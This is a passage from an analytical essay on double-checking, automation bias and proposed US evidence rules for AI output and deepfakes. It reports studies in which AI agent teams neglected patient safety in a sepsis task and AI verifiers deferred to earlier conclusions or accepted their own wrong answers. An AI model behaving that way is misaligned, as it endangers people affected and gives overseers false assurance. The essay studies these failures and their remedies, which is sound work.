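| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

As a panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of judges like Kohli's would never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges, however many were added. But this number does not predict how accurate the panel's vote will be. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members.

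Choosing models from different families usually reduces the correlation between their errors, but not by much. It fell from 0.53 to 0.34 in *SynthAVE*, and from 0.67 to 0.53 among 17 models that interpret images in *Hidden Clones* (2026). Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, choosing models from different companies made practically no difference. Claude, GPT and Grok were each wrong about 8% of the time. If two judges have that error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

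Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. Good judges will all disagree with the key where it is wrong, and when a judge errs on only 8% of items, a few wrong answers in the key can raise the correlation substantially. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed their result for the small models. But those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so the test is weak evidence about the leading models.

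### Deferring to an earlier verdict

A later checker who ignored an earlier verdict completely would often do worse, because the verdict is information. Relying on it goes wrong when the later checker trusts it more than it deserves, or assumes the earlier checker made a decision that nobody made.

Jurors may count on judges to have checked expert evidence. *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions* (2009) summarises two experiments that N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks ran with students as mock jurors. How much the students relied on scientific evidence depended heavily on whether they thought a judge had approved it. Schweitzer and Saks concluded that judges lend credence to testimony just by admitting it. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes a similar finding, that mock jurors criticised scientific evidence less when they saw it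 in a trial than when they reviewed it outside one.

A judge's decision to admit evidence often means less than jurors suppose. A judge who admits a printout of a face match may have decided only that a reasonable jury could find the printout genuine. In that case, jurors who take its admission as a sign that the match is right are relying on an opinion the judge did not give.

This also affects how strict the judge should be. In the earlier example, the judge's limit was a 29.6% chance of error, for a jury that misses a fifth of wrong matches. If jurors trust the evidence more because it was admitted, and so miss two-fifths, the limit falls to 17.8%. Real jurors may defer less than students, because they usually hear the other side attack the evidence, they can discuss it with each other, and the judge can warn them about it. But nobody knows how large the effect is in real trials.

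Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, but experts who had just seen the system do well were slow to notice that it had started making mistakes.

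Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group, whose suggestions were all correct. The gap therefore includes the help the other group got as well as the harm from the errors. But only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

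People in other experiments deferred much less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, and AI improved the participants' performance overall. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

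*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A statistical classifier could not distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had not received an assessment. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor could still follow an occasional bad suggestion without changing the notes enough for a classifier to detect.

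Some of this variation probably comes from how hard the outputs are to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify, and that showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help. If so, second checkers defer most on difficult outputs, where an organisation most wants a second opinion.

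AI checkers can defer too. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which a single model acted in turn as worker, verifier and director. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings about medical images and found that the agents' response depended on who had supposedly supplied the findings. The paper cites an earlier study in which bad advice misled doctors whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI.

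### Expecting someone else to look

A checker can have good reason to read less carefully when someone else will check the same output later. Suppose that 5% of outputs are defective, each defect that gets through causes a loss of 90, and careful reading reduces the checker's misses from 30% to 10% of defects. Without a second checker, the extra care prevents an average loss of 0.9 per output. If a later checker catches 80% of the defects the first one misses, the extra care prevents a loss of only 0.18, which may not be worth the time.

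If the later checker also counts on the earlier one, both may relax, and together they can miss more defects than one careful checker would. If the first checker misses 10% of defects when careful and 30% when relaxed, and the second misses 20% and 40%, then both will miss 12% of defects when relaxed, even if their errors are independent. The first checker working carefully alone would miss only 10%.

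Psychologists call a related problem diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

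Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams pursued business goals better than a single agent but paid less attention to ethical ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

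With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A team's good behavior on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

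Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. For the news task, this explanation clearly held for only one of the models.

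"Relaxing" may be the wrong word for what these agents did. They mostly stuck to their assigned parts, as a manager might want, and nobody's part was the safety of the whole. That explains why several obvious remedies failed:

- A group chat helped partly on the sepsis task with two models, and was unreliable otherwise.
- Having a reviewer approve each part did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't change this.
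- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a shared safety specification and also name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both measures, the sepsis teams matched single agents again, and the news teams nearly did, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. Either measure alone worked less consistently. The lead seems to have helped by getting someone to test the program and fix it, whereas the specification made agents more cautious without making them test more. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped similarly with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

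### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, but a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. In one of the few trials, on geriatric wards in Australia, Kruse and colleagues (1992) counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse gave them and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of about 29%.

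Pairs did much better in a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), who randomly assigned nurses to check medicines alone or with a partner. Only 9% of those working alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% of pairs. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two nurses checking independently at the solo rates would catch about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials, so there is no sign that having a partner made these nurses less careful. But there were only 43 pairs, and they knew they were in a study.

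Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give medication in an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of those doses got an independent check. Usually, the first nurse told the second what the answer should be. The required double-checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. When nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, the odds of an error were about 29% lower, but this doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, because nurses who ask for them may be more careful anyway. Nurses can apparently follow a double-check rule without checking independently.

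### Testing the remedies

Hiding the first verdict from the second checker addresses the problem in the children's hospital, where the second nurse usually knew the expected answer. But it also withholds useful information, since most earlier verdicts are right. An organisation can avoid most of that loss by asking the second checker to record an answer before seeing the first verdict, then explain any change. Courts can't hide a ruling on admissibility from jurors in this way, because jurors who hear a piece of evidence know that the judge admitted it.

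Hiding the verdict, or even who wrote the output, doesn't remove shared errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

A different model is more likely to catch those errors. In a study of 37 models, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off*, 2025) found that checking worked best when the checker and the model being checked came from different families. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family. Having the same model do the job in a different way helps less. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong,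 they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they used the same formal language and 22% if they used different ones. On another set of tasks, the figures were 10% and 6%.

It is hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had apparently written. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 43% of the errors, while one session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two sessions of GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The study was small, and Song had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

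A weak checker that makes different mistakes can catch more than a strong one that makes the same mistakes. Suppose the first judge is wrong 8% of the time, like the leading models above. If the second judge is also a leading model, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases. If it is a small open model that is wrong 34% of the time, both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, because Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and small open models. However, the small model would dispute a correct answer from the first judge in about 30% of all cases, compared with 3% for the leading model, and someone would have to resolve these false alarms.

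Checking against different evidence may work better than checking with a different model. A second face recognition program may well confuse the suspect with the same lookalike, but a check on whether the suspect was at the bank that day will not repeat that error.

The experiments with AI teams give good support for naming who is responsible, but a name alone is not enough. Nurses who double-check a medicine usually both sign for it, so two named people are responsible for the same dose. The safety lead in the experiments, by contrast, was the only agent with that role, was responsible for the whole system, and could change anyone's work. Naming a lead matters less than giving that person access to the whole output and the power to stop it.

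Planted errors can show whether any of these measures work. An organisation could give both checkers the same 200 planted errors. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, about 4 errors should get past both checkers if their misses are independent and about 16 if the correlation is 0.5, which is a large enough difference to detect.

The planted errors have to look like real ones. They also have to be rare, because a test full of errors would make the checkers look much better than they are. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

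An organisation can also use planted errors to find out which failure it has. It can show the second checker some of the defects with the first checker's approval attached and others without it. If the checker misses more of the approved ones, deference is the problem. The organisation can also tell checkers that they are the last to look at some outputs but not others, to see whether they relax when they expect another check. If the two checkers still miss the same defects when neither knows about the other, they share errors, and the organisation needs a different second checker. Courts can run such tests only on mock juries, because nobody may plant a false face match in a real trial.

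## Should a judge test an AI's conclusion before a jury hears it?

A prosecutor who wants a jury to hear about a face match can call either an expert to explain it or the officer who ran the search, who knows nothing about the software. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can admit the expert's evidence only after finding it more likely than not that the method is reliable, but the officer's evidence may not have to pass this test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to an AI's conclusion when no expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but it hasn't decided whether federal courts need the rule.

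### How a conclusion can avoid the test for experts

Rule 702 sets conditions for an expert witness's opinion. A program isn't a witness, so the rule doesn't clearly apply when the program's output reaches the jury as a printout or through a technician.

If a human examiner told the officer that the face in the video was the defendant's, the officer ordinarily couldn't repeat this in court, because it would be hearsay (a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that it is true). The prosecutor would have to call the examiner, whom the defence could cross-examine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Replacing the examiner with a program can therefore remove cross-examination as well as the judge's test.

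This rewards the wrong choice of witness, because a prosecutor whose expert would struggle to defend the program may do better to have the officer testify instead. In its draft note to judges, the committee says that a party should not be able to avoid Rule 702 this way.

A defence lawyer does have one good argument under the present rules, which is that the officer is really giving an expert's opinion. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that rest on specialised knowledge. The prosecutor would answer that the officer is only reporting what was on the screen. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

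Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has advised the committee on Rule 707 from the beginning. Her example of the problem is Cellebrite, whose software police use to copy the contents of phones. A copy of the defendant's messages needs no expert, because the jury can read them. But the software can also analyse the messages and pick out the defendant's key contacts. Roth told the committee that a judge could now let an ordinary witness present that conclusion without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

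Both versions of Rule 707 separate the two uses by whether a person giving the same information on the witness stand would need to be an expert. If so, the rule applies. Someone reading out a text message wouldn't need expertise, but someone naming the leader of a drug ring after studying the pattern of 40,000 messages probably would.

### Why an "accurate result" is not enough

Rule 901(b)(9) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a process "produces an accurate result". Suppose a police technician testifies that the program works well, and the defence produces a study in which it failed on blurred pictures. The judge finds the study more convincing and puts the chance that the program works on such pictures at 30%. If reasonable jurors could believe the technician, the match passes Rule 901(b)(9), even though the same judge would have to exclude it under Rule 702.

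The prosecutor may not need the technician in court. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate results. The defence can still object that the output is unreliable, according to the rule's note. But that objection must rest on another rule, and if neither Rule 702 nor the hearsay rule applies, the defence is left mostly with Rule 403, which favours letting the jury hear the evidence.

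The committee's draft note therefore says that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough. It adds that output that meets Rule 702 or 707 also satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), because the higher standard includes the lower one. That is true of accuracy, but a judge who is convinced that the program is reliable still has to ask whether the printout came from this search of this video, which Rule 707 wouldn't cover.

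### Four cases that only partly show the gap

Capra has pointed the committee to court cases in which computer output raised this kind of difficulty. Four of them show how varied the evidence is, and none is a perfect example of what Rule 707 would change.

*Gafford* involved the location of an AirTag, Apple's small tracking device. The tag has no satellite receiver. It sends a short-range signal to nearby Apple devices, which report their own positions, and the owner sees the tag on a map. An owner can truthfully testify that the map showed the tag at a particular house without knowing whether it could have been next door. This comes close to the gap, since the jury gets an estimate from a witness who can't explain its margin of error. But people disagree about whether such a system counts as AI.

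In *United States v. Gogic*, a cocaine-smuggling prosecution in New York, the evidence included decrypted messages. Decryption is easier to check than most computer output, because a wrong key normally produces gibberish. If jurors can read a coherent conversation, they have some evidence that the decryption worked, though not that the messages are complete or that the defendant wrote them. Requiring the full Rule 702 test for every decrypted message would add work without much benefit.

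In *Gatlin v. Welle*, Christopher Gatlin sued over a wrong face match. Police near St Louis had used face recognition on a poor image of a man who had beaten a security guard, and Gatlin spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Rule 707 wouldn't have prevented this, because no jury heard the match. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and they didn't govern this state prosecution.

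In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court had to decide whether a trustee had cost a trust money by keeping a property in the Bahamas. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to check his calculation of the loss. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge typed a similar question into Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000.

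The answers differed by only about 0.3%, which would hardly have affected the damages. More importantly, nobody could repeat the expert's check without knowing what he had asked. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing on it before admitting it.

Rule 702 would already have applied in a federal court because an expert presented the Copilot result. *Weber* supports testing AI output more than it supports adding a new rule, since the judge tested the output without one. The case also had no jury to protect. Of the four cases, only *Gafford* comes close to the situation Rule 707 addresses.

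### From "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence"

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI evidence in 2023. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment, and the Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, agreed in June 2025. Nobody involved had promised to adopt the rule. "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," said Furman, the advisory committee's chair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

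The first draft of the rule was two sentences long. The committee had received no comments on it by early November 2025. It held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026. Each witness at the second hearing had ten minutes, including questions, according to the schedule from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The committee had received 59 written comments by the February deadline, and the total later passed 70. Of those 59, three supported the rule without changes, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

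Capra prepared three new versions. In May 2026 the committee preferred the second, which differs from the published text in almost every clause.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
| When the rule applies | No expert presents the evidence, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave it | The same |
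| Test | A reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily necessary to get the evidence admitted, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | In the committee's note only | A condition of admission |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge can accept without proof |
| Definition | None | From a 2020 federal statute on AI |

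Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The new wording is meant to leave out things like faxes, emails and plain copies of phone data. It uses the statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said her department uses a different definition and that much of the technology in court combines AI with other software.

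The narrower wording also leaves out dangerous programs that aren't AI. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was conventional software. A US court might have treated its calculation of a missing sum as "machine-generated evidence", but would have found it harder to call the sum a product of artificial intelligence. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, in comments described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. This seems better than either draft. A conclusion needs testing because the jury can't see how the program reached it, which can be as true of ordinary code as of a neural network. Roth's wording would also spare judges a technical argument about what counts as AI.

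The new draft drops the exception for simple instruments, such as thermometers, because commenters found it vague. It instead exempts facts open to judicial notice, meaning facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps this way. Shapiro objected that judges' views on what is well established are too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expects some inconsistency until courts agree on a list.

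Under the new draft, the proponent "must establish" the four requirements, but the draft doesn't specify how sure the judge must be that they are met. The committee's note gives the standard as more likely than not, and Supreme Court precedent supports it. The omission could still cause trouble, because Rule 702 had the same one until 2023 and many judges left questions of reliability to the jury as a result. The proposed addition to Rule 104(a) would supply the standard if it takes effect first. Otherwise, the committee would be wise to copy the words "more likely than not" from Rule 702.

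### Who has to explain the program?

Those who wanted a rule disagreed most about whether AI evidence should ever reach a jury without an expert. Capra's first version would have required an expert to establish reliability. His third would also have required one at trial, so that the opponent had someone to cross-examine. The committee preferred a version that "ordinarily" requires an expert but lets the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

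That other proof would mainly be validation studies, in which someone runs the program on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. The committee's draft note mentions "convincing validation tests" and objective studies that indicate a low rate of error. A judge would need to know how many tests were behind the rate. A program that makes no mistakes in 20 tests could easily have a true error rate of 10%. In general, if the tests are independent and a program passes all n of them, the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

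1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 14% for 20 tests, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. A company could truthfully advertise "no errors in testing" in all three cases.

The tests also have to resemble the case. Under the draft note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the program in similar circumstances. A face-matching program would need to be tested on pictures as blurred as the still and on people like the defendant, since the British police program made far more false matches for Black women than for white men. A study of last year's version may not be enough either, because developers frequently update general-purpose assistants like Copilot, and the user may not know which version produced an answer.

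A judge can also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. The Copilot check in *Weber* would have failed this test. The note also warns about using a program for a purpose its makers didn't intend, which is a concern with face recognition. Police forces that treat a match only as a lead have decided it is reliable enough to start an investigation, but it needs to be more reliable if a prosecutor offers it to a jury as proof of identity.

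Many AI systems reach results in ways that nobody can fully explain. The draft note says a judge should usually reject output from a process that nobody can explain, but it lets an expert overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This exception will probably matter more than the rule for a modern face recognition program. The exception is sensible because people accept much human expertise on the same basis. A radiologist who can't say exactly why a shadow looks wrong may still have an excellent record. But relying on the exception makes the quality of the testing crucial.

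Roth noticed that the draft requires a party to "provide" an expert rather than to call one. She thinks this means a written statement might be enough, as it sometimes is now at hearings on expert evidence. The judge could then admit the match after reading an expert's account of the program, and the officer could present the match to a jury that never hears from the expert.

The notice clause is short but may do a lot of good, because a defence lawyer who first learns of an AI analysis in the middle of a trial has little chance of finding out what is wrong with it. But the clause requires only notice that the evidence is coming, not the program's test results. Under the note, judges should consider whether the opponent has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. Putting that in the rule itself would be stronger, because notes don't bind judges. Roth also asked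 for an exception for good cause, since a party may not know before the trial that it will need such evidence.

### What the jury loses without cross-examination

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the usual ways to attack shaky but admissible evidence. If an officer presents a face match, cross-examination reveals mostly that the officer doesn't know how the program works. Contrary evidence usually requires hiring an expert, so a defendant who can't hire one is left with the jury instructions.

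In the earlier example, the judge's limit was a 29.6% chance of error for a jury that misses a fifth of wrong matches. If the jury missed half of them because there was no expert to cross-examine, the limit would fall to 14.8%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much cross-examination improves jurors' judgment of AI output. But any drop in the jury's ability to catch errors is a reason for the judge to be more careful.

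Under Rule 707, the judge would apply the same threshold as for human experts, asking whether the method is more likely than not reliable. The draft tries to improve the proof the judge sees by ordinarily requiring an expert and early notice. This helps the judge directly, but it helps the jury only by keeping out some bad evidence, since it doesn't make the remaining evidence easier to judge.

The draft note's main help for jurors is that judges "should consider" warning them not to trust evidence just because a machine produced it. Jurors can't learn from this general warning whether the program is wrong once in ten searches or once in ten thousand. In the experiment by Garrett and colleagues described earlier, people who heard a specific error rate became less willing to convict on a fingerprint match. A warning would probably be more useful if the jury also heard an error rate for pictures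 like the one in the case. The judge might prefer to have that figure come from a witness or an agreement between the parties, to avoid seeming to take sides.

Capra's third version would have protected the jury better, since someone who understood the program would have to answer questions in front of the jurors. The objection is that it would only add to Rule 702 a requirement to use an expert, even for a program with an excellent record. In a small civil case, the expert might cost more than the dispute is worth. That objection is much weaker in a criminal trial, where the government has more money and the defendant may go to prison. A compromise would be to require a live expert only when prosecutors offer the output and the defence contests it.

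Another reason to prefer the judge is consistency. Whether a program works on blurred pictures of a given quality is a general question, so the answer should be the same in Boston and in Boise. If juries decide it, one may convict and another acquit on equally good matches from the same program, whereas a judge's written ruling can guide the next judge. A question such as whether the still came from the robbed shop arises only once, so there is less to gain from taking it away from the jury.

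### Do the objections still apply to the new draft?

Some opponents think Rule 707 is redundant. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also opposed the proposal as redundant. At the May meeting, Shapiro added that judges can demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

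Rule 611 is a weak substitute for Rule 707, because it governs the order and manner of presenting evidence and sets no standard of reliability. A judge might use it to demand an expert, but doesn't have to. The argument about Rule 702 is better, since a judge can read that rule together with Rule 701 to cover an officer who reports a match. Rule 707 would be redundant only if every judge did so, and in that case it would do little harm apart from disputes over its wording.

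The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. The foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise and limited government, supports the aims of Rule 707 but thinks its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others similarly feared that a rule on AI evidence offered without experts would prompt lawyers to stop using experts. Law360 quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

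Roth is right about the law, but a rule can still influence what lawyers think of trying. The published draft was open to this criticism because it set out a way to admit AI output without an expert witness and didn't require an expert even to prove reliability to the judge. The committee has since answered most of the criticism by normally requiring an expert, but it left an exception for "exceptional circumstances". The foundation's fear would be justified if judges came to treat every vendor's validation study as exceptional.

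A third group wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for the first hearing included the argument that the rule should be "custom-made for its purpose". Rule 702 is written for a witness's knowledge and opinions, and judges would have to adapt its language to models and training data. Capra replied that AI output often comes with an expert, so separate standards would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. Lawyers could then choose the easier test, which is the problem Rule 707 is supposed to solve. The committee kept Rule 702's requirements and put the questions about data and testing in its note. That seems better, especially because the technology will change and technical standards in the rule's text would be slow to amend.

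It is harder to tell whether the rule is premature. Shapiro told the committee that courts haven't yet seen the anticipated problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders are already seeing this evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with her that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

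These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. If an officer presents an AI analysis and nobody objects, there is no ruling to find. If the defendant pleads guilty after seeing the analysis, there is no trial. Reported cases would therefore be scarce whether the problem were rare or common but unnoticed. The committee could learn more by asking prosecutors and defenders how often they have offered or faced such evidence in the past year than by waiting for appeals.

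Each side also has a stake in the outcome. The Justice Department brings the federal prosecutions in which much of this evidence would appear, so it would have to pay for many of the experts. Defenders would gain a new ground for objecting. These interests are no reason to dismiss either account, but they make support from less partisan groups more informative. According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the college endorses the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. But LexVisio reports that critics expected much satellite litigation, meaning disputes about side issues such as whether a program counts as AI. The new definition probably makes that dispute more likely.

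The case for having a judge test these conclusions is stronger than the case for adopting this draft now. It would be strange to exclude a human expert's unreliable opinion but admit the same opinion from a program because nobody who understands it testified. But the committee has few clear examples of this happening in federal trials, and the draft's exceptions and definition still need better wording.

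### A rule that may never arrive

The committee agreed in May that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment. Judge James Dever, the Standing Committee's chair, suggested waiting, and the committee decided to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers first. The judiciary's next proposals, published in August and listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707.

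The experts were due to speak at the committee's October meeting. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, sent questions in advance. LCJ asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable for litigants and companies as the technology changes. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*).

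Neither draft has moved forward since, and as of early December no new version of Rule 707 was out for comment. By early November, Law360 was reporting that officials were moving closer to shelving the AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*.

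Even if Rule 707 were revived quickly, it would not take effect for years. Furman told the committee in May that a draft published in the summer of 2026 could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, the earliest date for a draft published in the summer of 2027 would be December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) also put any version more than three years away, and suggested that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

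The wait will be informative only if somebody records what happens during it. Defence lawyers can help by objecting under Rules 701 and 702 whenever witnesses present AI conclusions they can't explain. Judges would then have to rule, and the committee could read their decisions. Judges can already ask, without a new rule, for the program's error rate on similar cases or whether anyone can reproduce the result. The judge in *Weber* got a useful answer to the second question by typing the query into three computers.

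## Who should have to prove that a recording is fake or genuine?

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party openly offers as such. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has fabricated or altered with AI to pass as genuine, so the first question is whether it is authentic. US federal judges now ask only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a stricter test for disputed items, Rule 901(c), but has not approved it and is holding it in reserve in case courts need it.

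### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

Suppose prosecutors have a recorded phone call in which the defendant seems to plan a robbery, and he says someone cloned his voice. Under the present rule, a cousin's testimony that she recognises the voice is normally enough to get the recording to the jury, even if the judge suspects she is mistaken.

Under the draft, the defendant would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the call. His accusation alone wouldn't count. If he had nothing else, the ordinary rule would apply and the cousin's testimony would be enough.

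If he has more, the prosecutors must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. (The committee's May 2026 report says in one place that the "opponent" must prove this, but the text of the rule puts the burden on the proponent.) The cousin's testimony would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a good clone would fool her too. The prosecutors might instead produce the phone that recorded the call, the phone company's records or the other person on the line.

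A recording that passes both steps goes to the jury, and the defendant can attack it again there with the same evidence.

The first step exists because answering an accusation of fakery can cost far more than making one. If every objection obliged the proponent to hire a forensic expert, a tenant with 30 genuine clips of a leaking ceiling might have to drop most of them. The second step exists because jurors, who would otherwise have to catch the fakes, are poorly equipped to do so. Furman, the committee's chair, gave three reasons for treating deepfakes differently from older forgeries: they are easy to make, they are hard to detect, and jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Capra added that judges, unlike jurors, see many cases and will gain experience. The earlier formulas also showed that a judge should be stricter when the jury misses many fakes.

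The higher standard matters only when a reasonable jury could find that a recording is probably genuine but the judge isn't persuaded that it is. Capra told the committee about a federal court in Virginia that accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making proponents disprove fakery in every case. Capra said the draft would change both results.

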